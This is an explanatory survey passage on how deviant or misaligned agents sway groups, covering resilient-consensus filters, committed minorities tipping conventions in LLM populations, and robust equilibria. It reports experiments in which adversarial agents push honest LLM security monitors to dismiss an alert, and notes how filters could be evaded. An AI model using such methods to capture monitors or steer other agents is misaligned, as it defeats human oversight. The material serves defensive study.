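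Groups of language models can behave in much the same way. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that an averaging model from the social sciences closely matched how language models changed their opinions in discussion. In this averaging model, an agent may also hold on to its initial view, which limits the damage. Suppose 99 honest agents each give a weight of 20 per cent to their initial view and 80 per cent to what they hear, and one attacker never changes its opinion. By the paper's formulas, the attacker's opinion makes up about 5 per cent of the group's final average if every agent hears all the others and gives them equal attention. If the attacker is persuasive enough to get 30 per cent of each agent's attention, its share is 55 per cent. If it is the hub of a star-shaped network, where the others hear only the attacker, its share is 80 per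 cent.

### Dropping the extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a small change to the averaging rule, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). It assumes that at most *F* of an agent's neighbours are deviants, though the agent does not know which. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
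2. It drops the *F* highest values among those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It drops the *F* lowest values among those below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever remains.

With *F* = 1, robot 2 starts at 20 and receives 10, 30, 40 and 90. It drops 10 and 90 and averages its own 20 with 30 and 40, which gives 30. In the next round it receives 27.5, 30, 40 and 90, drops 27.5 and 90, and moves to 33.3.

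| Robot | Start | Averaging, round 1 | Averaging, round 2 | W-MSR, round 1 | W-MSR, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 48.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 38 | 48.8 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 39.6 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 49.6 | 40 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 44 | 50 | 40 | 36.7 |
| 6 (deviant) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Under W-MSR, the gap between the honest robots' highest and lowest headings shrinks from 40 degrees to less than 5 in two rounds, and the robots settle at 35 degrees.

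LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest values never leave the range in which they started, whatever the shape of the network. A value above every honest one survives the filter only if more than *F* values are at least as high, which is impossible because only deviants can send such values and there are at most *F* deviants. This is a safety guarantee in the sense used for agreement protocols, but it is loose, because a deviant can still move the result within the honest range. If robot 6 broadcasts 0 instead of 90, the others settle at 25 degrees instead of 35.

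### Which networks are robust enough

Agents can stay in the honest range without agreeing. For example, the honest agents may split into a high camp and a low camp. Each agent ignores up to *F* values above its own and up to *F* below, so a camp moves only if one of its members hears from more than *F* agents outside it. LeBlanc and colleagues express this condition as a property of networks.

Let *V*ᵢ be the neighbours of agent *i*. A set of agents *S* is *r*-reachable if some agent *i* in *S* has at least *r* neighbours outside *S*, that is, if |*V*ᵢ \ *S*| ≥ *r*. A network is *r*-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one of the two is *r*-reachable.

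This is not quite enough when there are deviants, because the only member of a camp with enough outside contacts may itself be one. A stricter property therefore counts such members. For two separate sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the members of each that have at least *r* neighbours outside their own set. The network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if every such pair meets at least one of these conditions:

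- |*X*₁| = |*S*₁|, so everyone in the first set has enough outside contacts.
- |*X*₂| = |*S*₂|, so everyone in the second set does.
- |*X*₁| + |*X*₂| ≥ *s*, so at least *s* agents across the two sets do.

The six robots' network is (2, 2)-robust. If two groups of robots have no members in common, at least one group has three members or fewer. Each robot in that group has four neighbours, and at most two of them are in the group, so at least two are outside it.

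The condition for agreement under W-MSR depends on where the deviants are and on whether they can tell different neighbours different things:

| Deviants | Messages | Condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| At most *F* in total | Same value to all neighbours | (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| At most *F* near any honest agent | Same value to all neighbours | (2*F* + 1)-robust is sufficient, (*F* + 1)-robust is necessary |
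| At most *F*, in total or near any honest agent | May differ between neighbours | The honest agents' own network is (*F* + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |

The local limit allows many more deviants overall, as long as they are spread out. It also requires more links. Of an agent's 2*F* + 1 outside contacts, *F* may be deviants and the filter may drop another *F*, which leaves one honest value to move the agent towards the other camp. But an attacker who can choose its targets would not spread them out. With *F* = 1, compromising two neighbours of the same agent is enough to exceed the limit.

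Agents in a network with many links can still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with each agent linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. Splitting this network would require removing five agents. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 50, and *F* = 2, each agent receives exactly two values that differ from its own and drops both, so no agent ever changes its value, even though there are no deviants.

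W-MSR fails here because it uses only local information. Other methods could withstand two broadcasting deviants in the same network, but their agents need to know more of its layout to compare messages that arrived by separate routes. The difference between the methods can be very large. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example that, for a hundred agents, would consist of two fully linked groups of fifty, with each agent also linked to one counterpart in the other group. Splitting this network would require removing fifty agents, yet W-MSR stalls with *F* = 1.

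Such networks may be rare in practice. Zhang and colleagues show that connectivity and robustness largely go together in three common models of random networks. They also prove that checking whether a particular network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network.

Robustness is easier to build in from the start. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that a small robust network stays robust as it grows if each newcomer is linked to at least *r* + *s* − 1 existing members, whichever they are. To withstand five broadcasting deviants among a hundred purchasing agents, one could link the first 11 agents to one another and then link each newcomer to any 11 existing members. This takes 1,034 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent is linked to every other.

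### Why nearly half the agents can be deviants

In a complete network, where every agent hears every other, W-MSR can withstand up to 49 deviants out of 100, well above the one-third bound for Byzantine agents. It can exceed that bound because each of these deviants sends the same value to everyone. LeBlanc and colleagues call such agents "malicious" and reserve "Byzantine" for agents that may also send different values to different neighbours.

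Suppose 33 of 99 agents are deviants, and half of the 66 honest agents hold the value 10 while the other half hold 50. If the deviants can send different messages to different agents, they send 10 to the low group and 50 to the high group. Each honest agent then receives only 33 values that differ from its own, all from the other honest group, and drops them, so the two groups never converge. If the deviants must broadcast a single value, they can match only one group. When they broadcast 10, each honest agent at 50 receives 66 lower values, drops 33 of them and moves towards the rest.

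The two limits follow from the conditions above. A complete network of *n* agents is (*r*, *s*)-robust for every *s* when *r* is at most *n*/2, rounded up. If the deviants broadcast, the condition is therefore *F* + 1 ≤ ⌈*n*/2⌉, which allows 49 deviants among 100 agents. If they can send different messages to different agents, only the *n* − *F* honest agents count, so the condition becomes *F* + 1 ≤ ⌈(*n* − *F*)/2⌉. This is equivalent to the familiar *n* ≥ 3*F* + 1 and allows 33 deviants.

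Robots that watch each other move, or share a radio channel, may come close to true broadcasting. Purchasing agents that exchange private messages are not broadcasting, so the higher limit would apply to them only if they had to post their values where all the others could see them.

### Filters around language models

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put a filter of this kind around language-model agents that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. It removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. The 15 honest agents ran on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and everyone heard everyone. In ten trials for each setting, with *f* fixed at 6, the results were:

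| Deviants | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter therefore worked even when it allowed for more deviants than there were, and it helped when there were none. The filter made little difference in a sparser network that could in theory withstand four deviants, because the unfiltered agents already agreed most of the time. The deviants were also easy to filter out, because they had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the range and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could evade it with proposals inside the honest range.

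Most of what language models discuss has no highest or lowest value. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the number line with a score. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers a question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives by working through the problem itself.
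3. Among the answers that it scores below its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. It reconsiders its own answer in light of those that remain, then rates it again.

Scoring by the receiver closes the loophole in the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, which lets a liar win by claiming complete confidence.

Lee and colleagues require an (*F* + 1)-robust network. Every agent then has at least *F* + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering. Even after each agent discards *F* neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. This guarantee is weaker than the one for W-MSR. That agent may not be honest, and the group may not agree or reach the right answer.

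The main tests used seven agents, with *F* = 3 and six rounds of discussion. Four agents ran on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one was an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. In the HMMT-25 test there were three adversaries and no weak agents. These are the results for complete networks:

| Benchmark | Strong model | Strong agents' accuracy before discussion | After Self-Anchored Consensus | After Zheng and colleagues' method |
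|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 harder problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 78% | 50% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 17% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 67% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 10% |

The starting figures are for the Self-Anchored Consensus runs, and the other method's figures were within four percentage points of these. Results on sparser robust networks were similar.

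The protocol contained the adversaries, while the older method collapsed. But on four of the five benchmarks, the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. On HMMT-25, a majority vote before any discussion would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents had already solved every problem. The weak agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42 to 55 per cent. The protocol also takes 91 language model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

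The adversaries were also a weak test of the scoring, because they sent stored answers to unrelated questions, which a competent model can easily recognise as wrong. Plausible but faulty solutions would be a much harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack.

### When the outlier is right

W-MSR cannot distinguish a deviant from an honest agent that knows something the others do not. Suppose robot 6 is honest and broadcasts 90 because it alone has seen that the other headings lead off a cliff. Its neighbours still drop its value. Robot 6 now follows the rule too, so in the first round it drops 10, averages its own 90 with 20, 40 and 50, and moves to 50. All six robots settle at 35, the same heading as when robot 6 was a deviant.

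An agent using the filter ignores unusual values unless more than *F* of its neighbours report them. A large *F* therefore has a drawback that the tests by Anand and Pappas could not reveal, because their agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. If a hundred purchasing agents set *F* at 5 when they estimate a fair price, and only five or fewer honest agents have learned of a coming shortage, those agents will have no effect on the others.

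Scoring answers by their content can avoid this, because a lone agent with a correct proof may convince others that can follow it, but it fails when the listeners are poor judges. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong even though its neighbours are reliable. Reasoning alone also does little to help an agent check a claim such as "this supplier is about to go bankrupt" without access to the evidence.

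## How a committed minority changes what the majority does

Agreement protocols and filters fix in advance how an honest agent responds to messages. Many agents instead do whatever works with the partners they meet. Suppose the hundred purchasing agents can check sellers on either of two rating services, and two agents can compare findings only if they use the same one. All of them use service X until the five misaligned agents switch to service Y, which they control, for every exchange. The five succeed if enough aligned agents find it worthwhile to match them, even though they send no hidden instructions and win no vote.

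A shared habit of this kind is a convention. A committed minority is a group of agents that promote one behaviour whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that this group must make up to move the whole population to its behaviour.

### The naming game

Researchers usually study conventions with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents try to use the same name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analysed a version with two names. Each agent keeps a list of one or both names, and the speaker in each pair says one at random from its list. If the listener already has that name, both agents keep only that name. If not, the listener adds it. Committed agents always say the new name and never change their lists.

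A listener that knows only the old name converts after hearing the new one twice in a row. It adds the new name the first time and drops the old one the second time. Hearing the old name in between undoes the first step. When there are only a few committed agents, a listener rarely hears the new name twice in a row, but each convert also uses the new name, which makes the next conversion more likely.

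In a large population where everyone can meet, the critical mass is about 10 per cent. In Xie and colleagues' equations, when 5 per cent of agents are committed, about 93 per cent of the others still know only the old name. That figure falls gradually to about 72 per cent as the committed share grows, then drops to zero at the critical point. Below that point, a chance run of meetings will eventually switch any finite population to the committed agents' name, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size. A committed share of 5 per cent is therefore more dangerous in a population of 100 than in one of 10,000.

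The 10 per cent figure depends on the details of the model. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold ranges from 10 to 40 per cent when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a simulation in which agents on a real social network talked in groups and communicated imperfectly. In that simulation, one committed individual among 327 overturned the convention.

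### A tipping point among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested critical mass with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began pushing a different one.

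In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, a majority adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name most likely to match their next partner's, based on the names recent partners used. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted the participants' behaviour well. A simplified calculation shows how the tipping point arises. Let *C* be the committed share and *x* the share of everyone else using the new name. The probability that a remembered partner used the new name is then *C* + (1 − *C*)*x*. A person switches if more than six of the 12 remembered partners used it, and half the time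 if exactly six did. With 20 per cent committed, *x* settles below 2 per cent, but with 25 per cent it rises slowly from 3 to 5 to 7 per cent and eventually accelerates until everyone has switched. In the full model, the critical mass is 24.3 per cent for large populations.

The threshold is higher than in the model of Xie and colleagues because two encounters with the new name are no longer enough to make an agent switch. A longer memory raises it further, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not universal, and their participants had no reason to prefer either name. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) summarises later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, which showed that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point.

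### Language models and unequal conventions

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game. Most groups contained 24 copies of one model. Each agent saw its last five interactions and had instructions to maximise its points, with 100 for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch. Groups settled on shared names without any central direction, and when they started afresh with two names, they tended to favour one of them. Ashery and colleagues call this the strong convention. They then measured how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention:

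| Model | To overturn the weak convention | To overturn the strong convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The zero means that groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak convention even without a committed minority. These figures are rough because they come from only ten runs per setting, and only three for Llama 3.

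Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed which convention was strong. Llama 3.1 showed no detectable preference on its first move, choosing the letter M 50.8 per cent of the time and Q the rest. A preference emerged from how it reacted to experience. After failing once with each letter, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time if it had tried M first, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time if it had tried Q first.

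*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to sets of several conventions in large populations, using equations based on the responses of four smaller models. In populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the thresholds in the two directions were 21 and 29 per cent. A population therefore has no single threshold, because the critical mass depends on which convention is replacing which. A committed minority that could not move the purchasing agents from service X to service Y might still move them to service Z.

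An attacker may also move a population to a target convention through an intermediate one. Flint and colleagues found cases where two easy steps replaced a direct change that needed a majority or was impossible. However, fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate convention took fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. If the same agents carry out both steps, the attacker needs only enough agents for the harder step, but even then few routes took fewer agents than the direct change.

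The attacker may not need to promote the intermediate convention, because adding a third option sometimes lowered the threshold, especially for the hardest changes. Where a direct change was possible, committed agents could often leave before it was complete, although in 3 to 13 per cent of cases leaving early let the third convention take over. All the conventions in these simulations rewarded agents equally, so a rating service that led to visibly worse purchases would probably be harder to impose than these results suggest.

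The committed agents' position in the network can matter as much as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few hubs had many more links than the rest. The median critical mass was 3 per cent if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest links. If these thresholds applied to the hundred purchasing agents, the five misaligned ones could succeed from the best-connected positions.

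### Populations that stay tipped

Removing a committed minority does not always undo its effect. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, by De Marzo and colleagues, measured how nine language models chose between two opinions after reading a list of what every other agent supported. Let *m* be the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and opinions, the probability of choosing A closely followed

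*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the agents' own bias, which is positive if they favour A. If β is at most 1, the population has only one stable position. If β is greater than 1, it can also remain stuck in the position that its members are biased against, provided that

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the hundred opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

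Committed agents change the balance that everyone else sees. If there are *z* committed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting the position *s* (1 for A, −1 for B), the population settles where

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + *z*(*s* − *m*),

with *m* now covering all the agents. The critical value of *z* is the point at which the population's current position is no longer a solution. For β = 2, the equation gives these results:

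| Bias towards the current position | Committed opponents needed per 100 ordinary agents | After the opponents leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | The population returns |
| 0.1 | 28 | It stays tipped |
| −0.2 (agents favour the other position) | 4 | It stays tipped |

In simulations with 50 ordinary Gemma agents, 35 committed agents (41 per cent of the total) tipped the population's opinion on how to classify gender, and the change lasted after they left. But even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect on opinion about renewable energy. The thresholds below 10 per cent that De Marzo and colleagues report for some opinions are therefore far from typical.

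The set-up probably exaggerates conformity, because the agents saw only a list of opinions, without facts or arguments. But agents respond to the opinions they see rather than the number of agents who hold them, so five purchasing agents that post ten times as often as the others could look like a third of the population.

### Forecasting an attack from attack-free logs

In the main scenario of Magistrali and Shani's experiment, monitors judged an alert about a large data transfer that followed a change of permissions. The transfer had gone to an approved backup company, and all the records matched, including a log line that had arrived late. In each round, twelve randomly drawn pairs of monitors met, and each monitor chose to escalate or dismiss the alert without seeing its partner's current choice. Each then recorded both choices in a memory of its last five meetings. After 15 rounds, Magistrali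 and Shani replaced some of the twelve monitors with adversaries that always dismissed the alert and gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason.

Even without adversaries, the groups behaved differently from a single monitor. Alone, the model had a 34 per cent probability of dismissing this alert and a 39 per cent probability of dismissing a nearly identical one in which the log line was still missing. In groups, the probabilities were about 54 and 26 per cent.

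The forecast uses records from these attack-free rounds:

1. For each number *d* from 0 to 5, calculate *g*(*d*), the average probability that a monitor dismisses when *d* of its five remembered partners did.
2. Suppose honest monitors dismiss with probability *m*, and *k* of the *N* monitors are adversaries. A remembered partner then dismissed with probability φ = [(*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*]/*N*.
3. Average *g*(*d*) over all possible memories: *F*(*m*) = Σ (5 choose *d*) φ^*d* (1 − φ)^(5 − *d*) *g*(*d*), summed from *d* = 0 to 5.
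4. Find the value of *m* for which *F*(*m*) = *m*. At this fixed point, the honest monitors' behaviour produces memories that lead to the same behaviour.

Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks, with four runs for each number of adversaries:

| Adversaries among 12 monitors | Forecast probability of dismissal by honest monitors | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
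| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors are all below one percentage point. The official test allowed an error of five points, and a constant guess of 65 per cent would also have passed. But assuming that the attack would change nothing would have been wrong by 11 points on average. Forecasts from the same records for groups of up to 48 were also within five points, though consistently a little too high. The method did much worse on the alert with the missing log line, where it predicted 48 per cent at the end of a 30-round attack by six adversaries and the measured figure was 60 per cent.

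No sudden tipping occurred in the main scenario. The five adversaries made up 42 per cent of the group of twelve, well above the critical mass in Centola and colleagues' experiment, but they raised the honest monitors' dismissals by only about 15 points.

These results come from a narrow setting, since all the group experiments used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its instructions rewarded matching a partner and penalised differing, so the conformity was built in. The alert was also borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong. Magistrali and Shani tried to include Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, but those models' answers to the alerts were too close to 0 or 100 per cent, or depended too much on the order of the options, to calibrate a forecast. They do not treat this as evidence that those models resist social pressure.

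A clear rule made a large difference. In a separate test, a written policy forbade dismissing any alert with a missing audit record. With six silent adversaries, the honest monitors dismissed such alerts 1.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as without an attack. When the adversaries gave reasons, the rate rose to 4.9 per cent.

### Whether it helps to see other agents' reasons

Honest monitors might resist better if they could read each other's reasons as well as their choices. The first test used the alert with the missing log line and three adversaries that gave reasons. The attack raised dismissals from 26 to 47 per cent when the honest monitors' reasons were hidden, but dismissals fell from 43 to 41 per cent when those reasons were visible. The attack had less effect with visible reasons in all eight paired runs, but showing the reasons had already made dismissals much more common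 before the attack began.

Magistrali and Shani therefore ran a stricter test on the main alert. They continued each group both with and without six adversaries, and in some groups they replaced the honest monitors' reasons with random words of the same length. A group again counted as captured only if at least three quarters of its honest members dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row.

| Honest reasons | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals under attack | Attacked groups captured |
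|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Visible | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Real reasons again reduced the attack's effect, from 14 points to about 3. They did not prevent capture, because the monitors were already closer to the threshold. An owner who looked only at the change caused by the attack would have judged visible reasons a success.

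### What decides whether a captured population recovers

Whether a population recovers by itself depends mainly on how strongly its members respond to one another. Suppose an agent sees dismissals become one percentage point more common. If its own probability of dismissing rises by less than one point, a disturbance shrinks as it spreads, and the group returns to its only stable level of dismissals after the adversaries leave. If the probability rises by more than one point over some range, the group may have a second stable level, which can persist without the adversaries.

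In the formula from De Marzo and colleagues, the steepest response is exactly β, which is why populations can get stuck only when β is greater than 1. For Magistrali and Shani's main alert, one more dismissal among five remembered partners, a 20-percentage-point increase in the evidence, raised a monitor's probability of dismissing by at most 18 points. The ratio is 0.9, so the fitted model has only one resting level, but the uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.02 extends just above 1. Magistrali and Shani calculate that the ratio would exceed 1 if the monitors chose somewhat less randomly, though they did not test this in groups.

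The recoveries fit this account. After the adversaries had captured a group, Magistrali and Shani removed them, replaced them with new honest monitors, or made them honest but left their memories in place. In every run, the original honest members left the captured state within nine rounds. Short memories probably helped, since each monitor took part in about two meetings per round and replaced its whole memory in two or three rounds. In a separate test, the average dismissal rate returned to about 53 per cent whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

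The later recaptures may have happened by chance. They occurred only in the four groups whose adversaries had been removed, 48 to 56 rounds after the removal. Those groups had six members left, and five of them dismissing at once was enough to count as a capture. Other groups of twelve that had never faced an adversary also met the capture criterion in 4 of 16 runs, while none of the ten attack-free groups of 24 or 48 did. A larger size protects a population from such accidents if it has a single resting level, but if it has two, a larger size makes the wrong one harder to escape, because a chance reversal requires more agents to change at about the same time.

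Removing the misaligned agents is not enough to free a population that is already stuck. Owners could also reset many agents at once, or add committed agents of their own. In the example with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, it takes 28 committed misaligned agents per 100 ordinary agents to tip the population, but only about 11 committed aligned agents to tip it back, because the ordinary agents already favour the aligned side. The drawback is that committed aligned agents would hold to a convention just as firmly if it were mistaken.

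Owners could estimate how steep the response is from logs recorded before any attack, but those logs may contain few examples of the situations that matter most. In Magistrali and Shani's data, the steepest step depended on cases where all five remembered partners had dismissed, and the attack-free logs contained only 185 such decisions.

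## Equilibria that survive coalitions and faulty players

Agents that copy their partners can follow a few committed agents into a bad outcome. Agents that calculate their own payoffs are not necessarily safer, even at a Nash equilibrium, which ensures only that no single agent gains by deviating while all the others keep to their strategies.

A small game from Abraham and colleagues shows that a Nash equilibrium can fail when two agents cooperate. Each of a hundred agents plays 0 or 1. If all play 0, each gets 1. If exactly two play 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Everyone playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to 1 alone gets nothing. But two agents that switch together double their payoffs and leave the other 98 with nothing.

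The bargaining game described earlier has a different weakness. No coalition gains by going home, but a single irrational agent that does so ruins the outcome for everyone who stays.

### Resilience, immunity and robustness

In 2006, Abraham and colleagues defined one property for each of these two dangers and a third that combines them. Let σ be the strategies the agents are supposed to follow and *u*ᵢ the payoff of agent *i*.

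- σ is *k*-resilient if no member of any coalition *C* of up to *k* agents gains, however the coalition deviates: *u*ᵢ(coalition deviates, rest follow σ) ≤ *u*ᵢ(σ) for every *i* in *C*.
- σ is *t*-immune if no set *T* of up to *t* agents can hurt the others, whatever it does: *u*ᵢ(*T* does anything, rest follow σ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ) for every *i* outside *T*.
- σ is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it has both properties and a coalition of *k* still cannot gain when *t* other agents behave arbitrarily, even if those agents help it.

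In a (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium, *k* limits how many selfish agents can coordinate, and *t* limits how many agents can be faulty. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. For a hundred agents, staying at the bargaining table is 99-resilient but not even 1-immune.

The definition of resilience is strict because it counts a coalition as a threat even if only one member gains. Abraham and colleagues chose this definition because one player may control the others by hijacking, threatening or paying them. For example, an attacker who has taken over ten purchasing agents does not care if nine of their owners lose money.

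### Replacing a trusted mediator with talk

Many games have better equilibria if the players can use a mediator, a trusted third party that collects private information and advises each player what to do. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gives the example of bidding for oil drilling rights, where a public bid would reveal useful information to rivals. But a market whose members keep changing may have no third party they all trust.

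Abraham and colleagues proved that players can replace the mediator with cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, whenever *n* > 3(*k* + *t*). Under this condition, any (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium with a mediator has an equally robust counterpart without one, and the designer need not know the players' payoffs.

The bound comes from a method of hiding numbers. Suppose the purchasing agents want to know the average price they paid for paper, but none wants to reveal its own. Each agent splits its price into 100 shares, one for every agent, so that any *m* shares reveal the price and *m* − 1 reveal nothing. The agents calculate with the shares and pool only the shares of the result. This has two requirements:

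- Colluders and faulty agents hold up to *k* + *t* shares between them. To keep the prices secret, *m* must be at least *k* + *t* + 1.
- The same agents may send false shares of the result. The others can still work out the correct result if *n* is at least *m* + 2(*k* + *t*).

Together these give *n* ≥ 3(*k* + *t*) + 1, which is the one-third bound with the colluders counted as liars. If five of the hundred agents are faulty, the method tolerates a coalition of up to 28 others.

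### What punishment and known payoffs add

Treating selfish agents as liars ignores what they want. If recovering the result takes all 100 shares, an agent that withholds its share while the other 99 send theirs learns the result alone. To discourage this, the protocol runs in rounds. In each round, the shares contain the real result with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and agents learn which only after sending their shares. If anyone withholds a share, everyone stops for good.

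Suppose an agent values the result at 3 if everyone learns it, at 10 if it alone does, and at 0 if nobody does. Withholding a share brings 10α on average, so it does not pay as long as α is at most 0.3. In general, the limit is

α ≤ (*u*(all learn) − *u*(none learn)) / (*u*(best case) − *u*(none learn)).

With a suitable α, this protocol withstands even coalitions of 99. Stopping is a punishment strategy, a response that leaves deviators worse off than if they had kept to the equilibrium. But the designer has to know the payoffs to choose α. If a rival would pay an agent 30 for exclusive knowledge of the result, withholding at α = 0.3 is worth 9, and the agent deviates. A hostile agent can also make this version fail for everyone by sending nothing. To tolerate *t* faulty agents, the protocol has to continue when up to *t* shares are missing, so it can withstand only smaller coalitions.

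*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows how large the group must be under different conditions. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2019) does the same for the case where messages may take arbitrarily long. The last column below applies the conditions from both papers to a hundred agents, five of them faulty.

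| Messages | What else is available | Condition | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Nothing | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 28 |
| On time | Punishment strategy and known payoffs | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 42 |
| On time | Broadcasting, small error allowed | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 44 |
| On time | Cryptography, small error allowed | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 84 |
| On time | Cryptography and a register of keys, small error allowed | *n* > *k* + *t* | 94 |
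| Any delay | Nothing | *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | 19 |
| Any delay | Punishment strategy and known payoffs | *n* > 3*k* + 4*t* | 26 |

The register records which signing key belongs to which agent, so the agents have to trust the register instead of a mediator. If a group is too small to meet the first condition, a protocol without errors cannot in general have a fixed last round, because the threat of punishment would at some point stop deterring agents.

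Halpern (2021) argues that markets and the internet are best viewed as systems without a limit on delays, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for purchasing agents. In such systems, an agent cannot tell whether a silent partner is cheating or slow, so it may never punish anyone. The figure of 26 assumes that each agent leaves instructions in advance, like a will, for an executor to carry out the punishment if the talk never ends. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the limit of 4(*k* + *t*) cannot be improved in general, though talk may still be enough for smaller groups in particular games.

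Recent agreement protocols also set colluders against one another. *SNARE* (2026) describes "baiting", in which the protocol rewards coalition members that expose the coalition. This is meant to tolerate more deviants than the ordinary fault budget allows, assuming that some of them will betray the others for money. *STAKE* (2026) points out that relying on this is a weakness because Byzantine members can offer bribes too, and the larger their share of the group, the more power they have to draw selfish members in.

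### Why robust equilibria are rare

The mediator theorems assume an equilibrium that is robust when a mediator is present, and many games have none. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but it may have no equilibrium that is resilient against even two agents acting together. Suppose three agents divide a rebate of 3 by majority vote. Whatever the division, the two that receive least have at most 2 between them, and they can outvote the third and share all 3. No 2-resilient equilibrium therefore exists.

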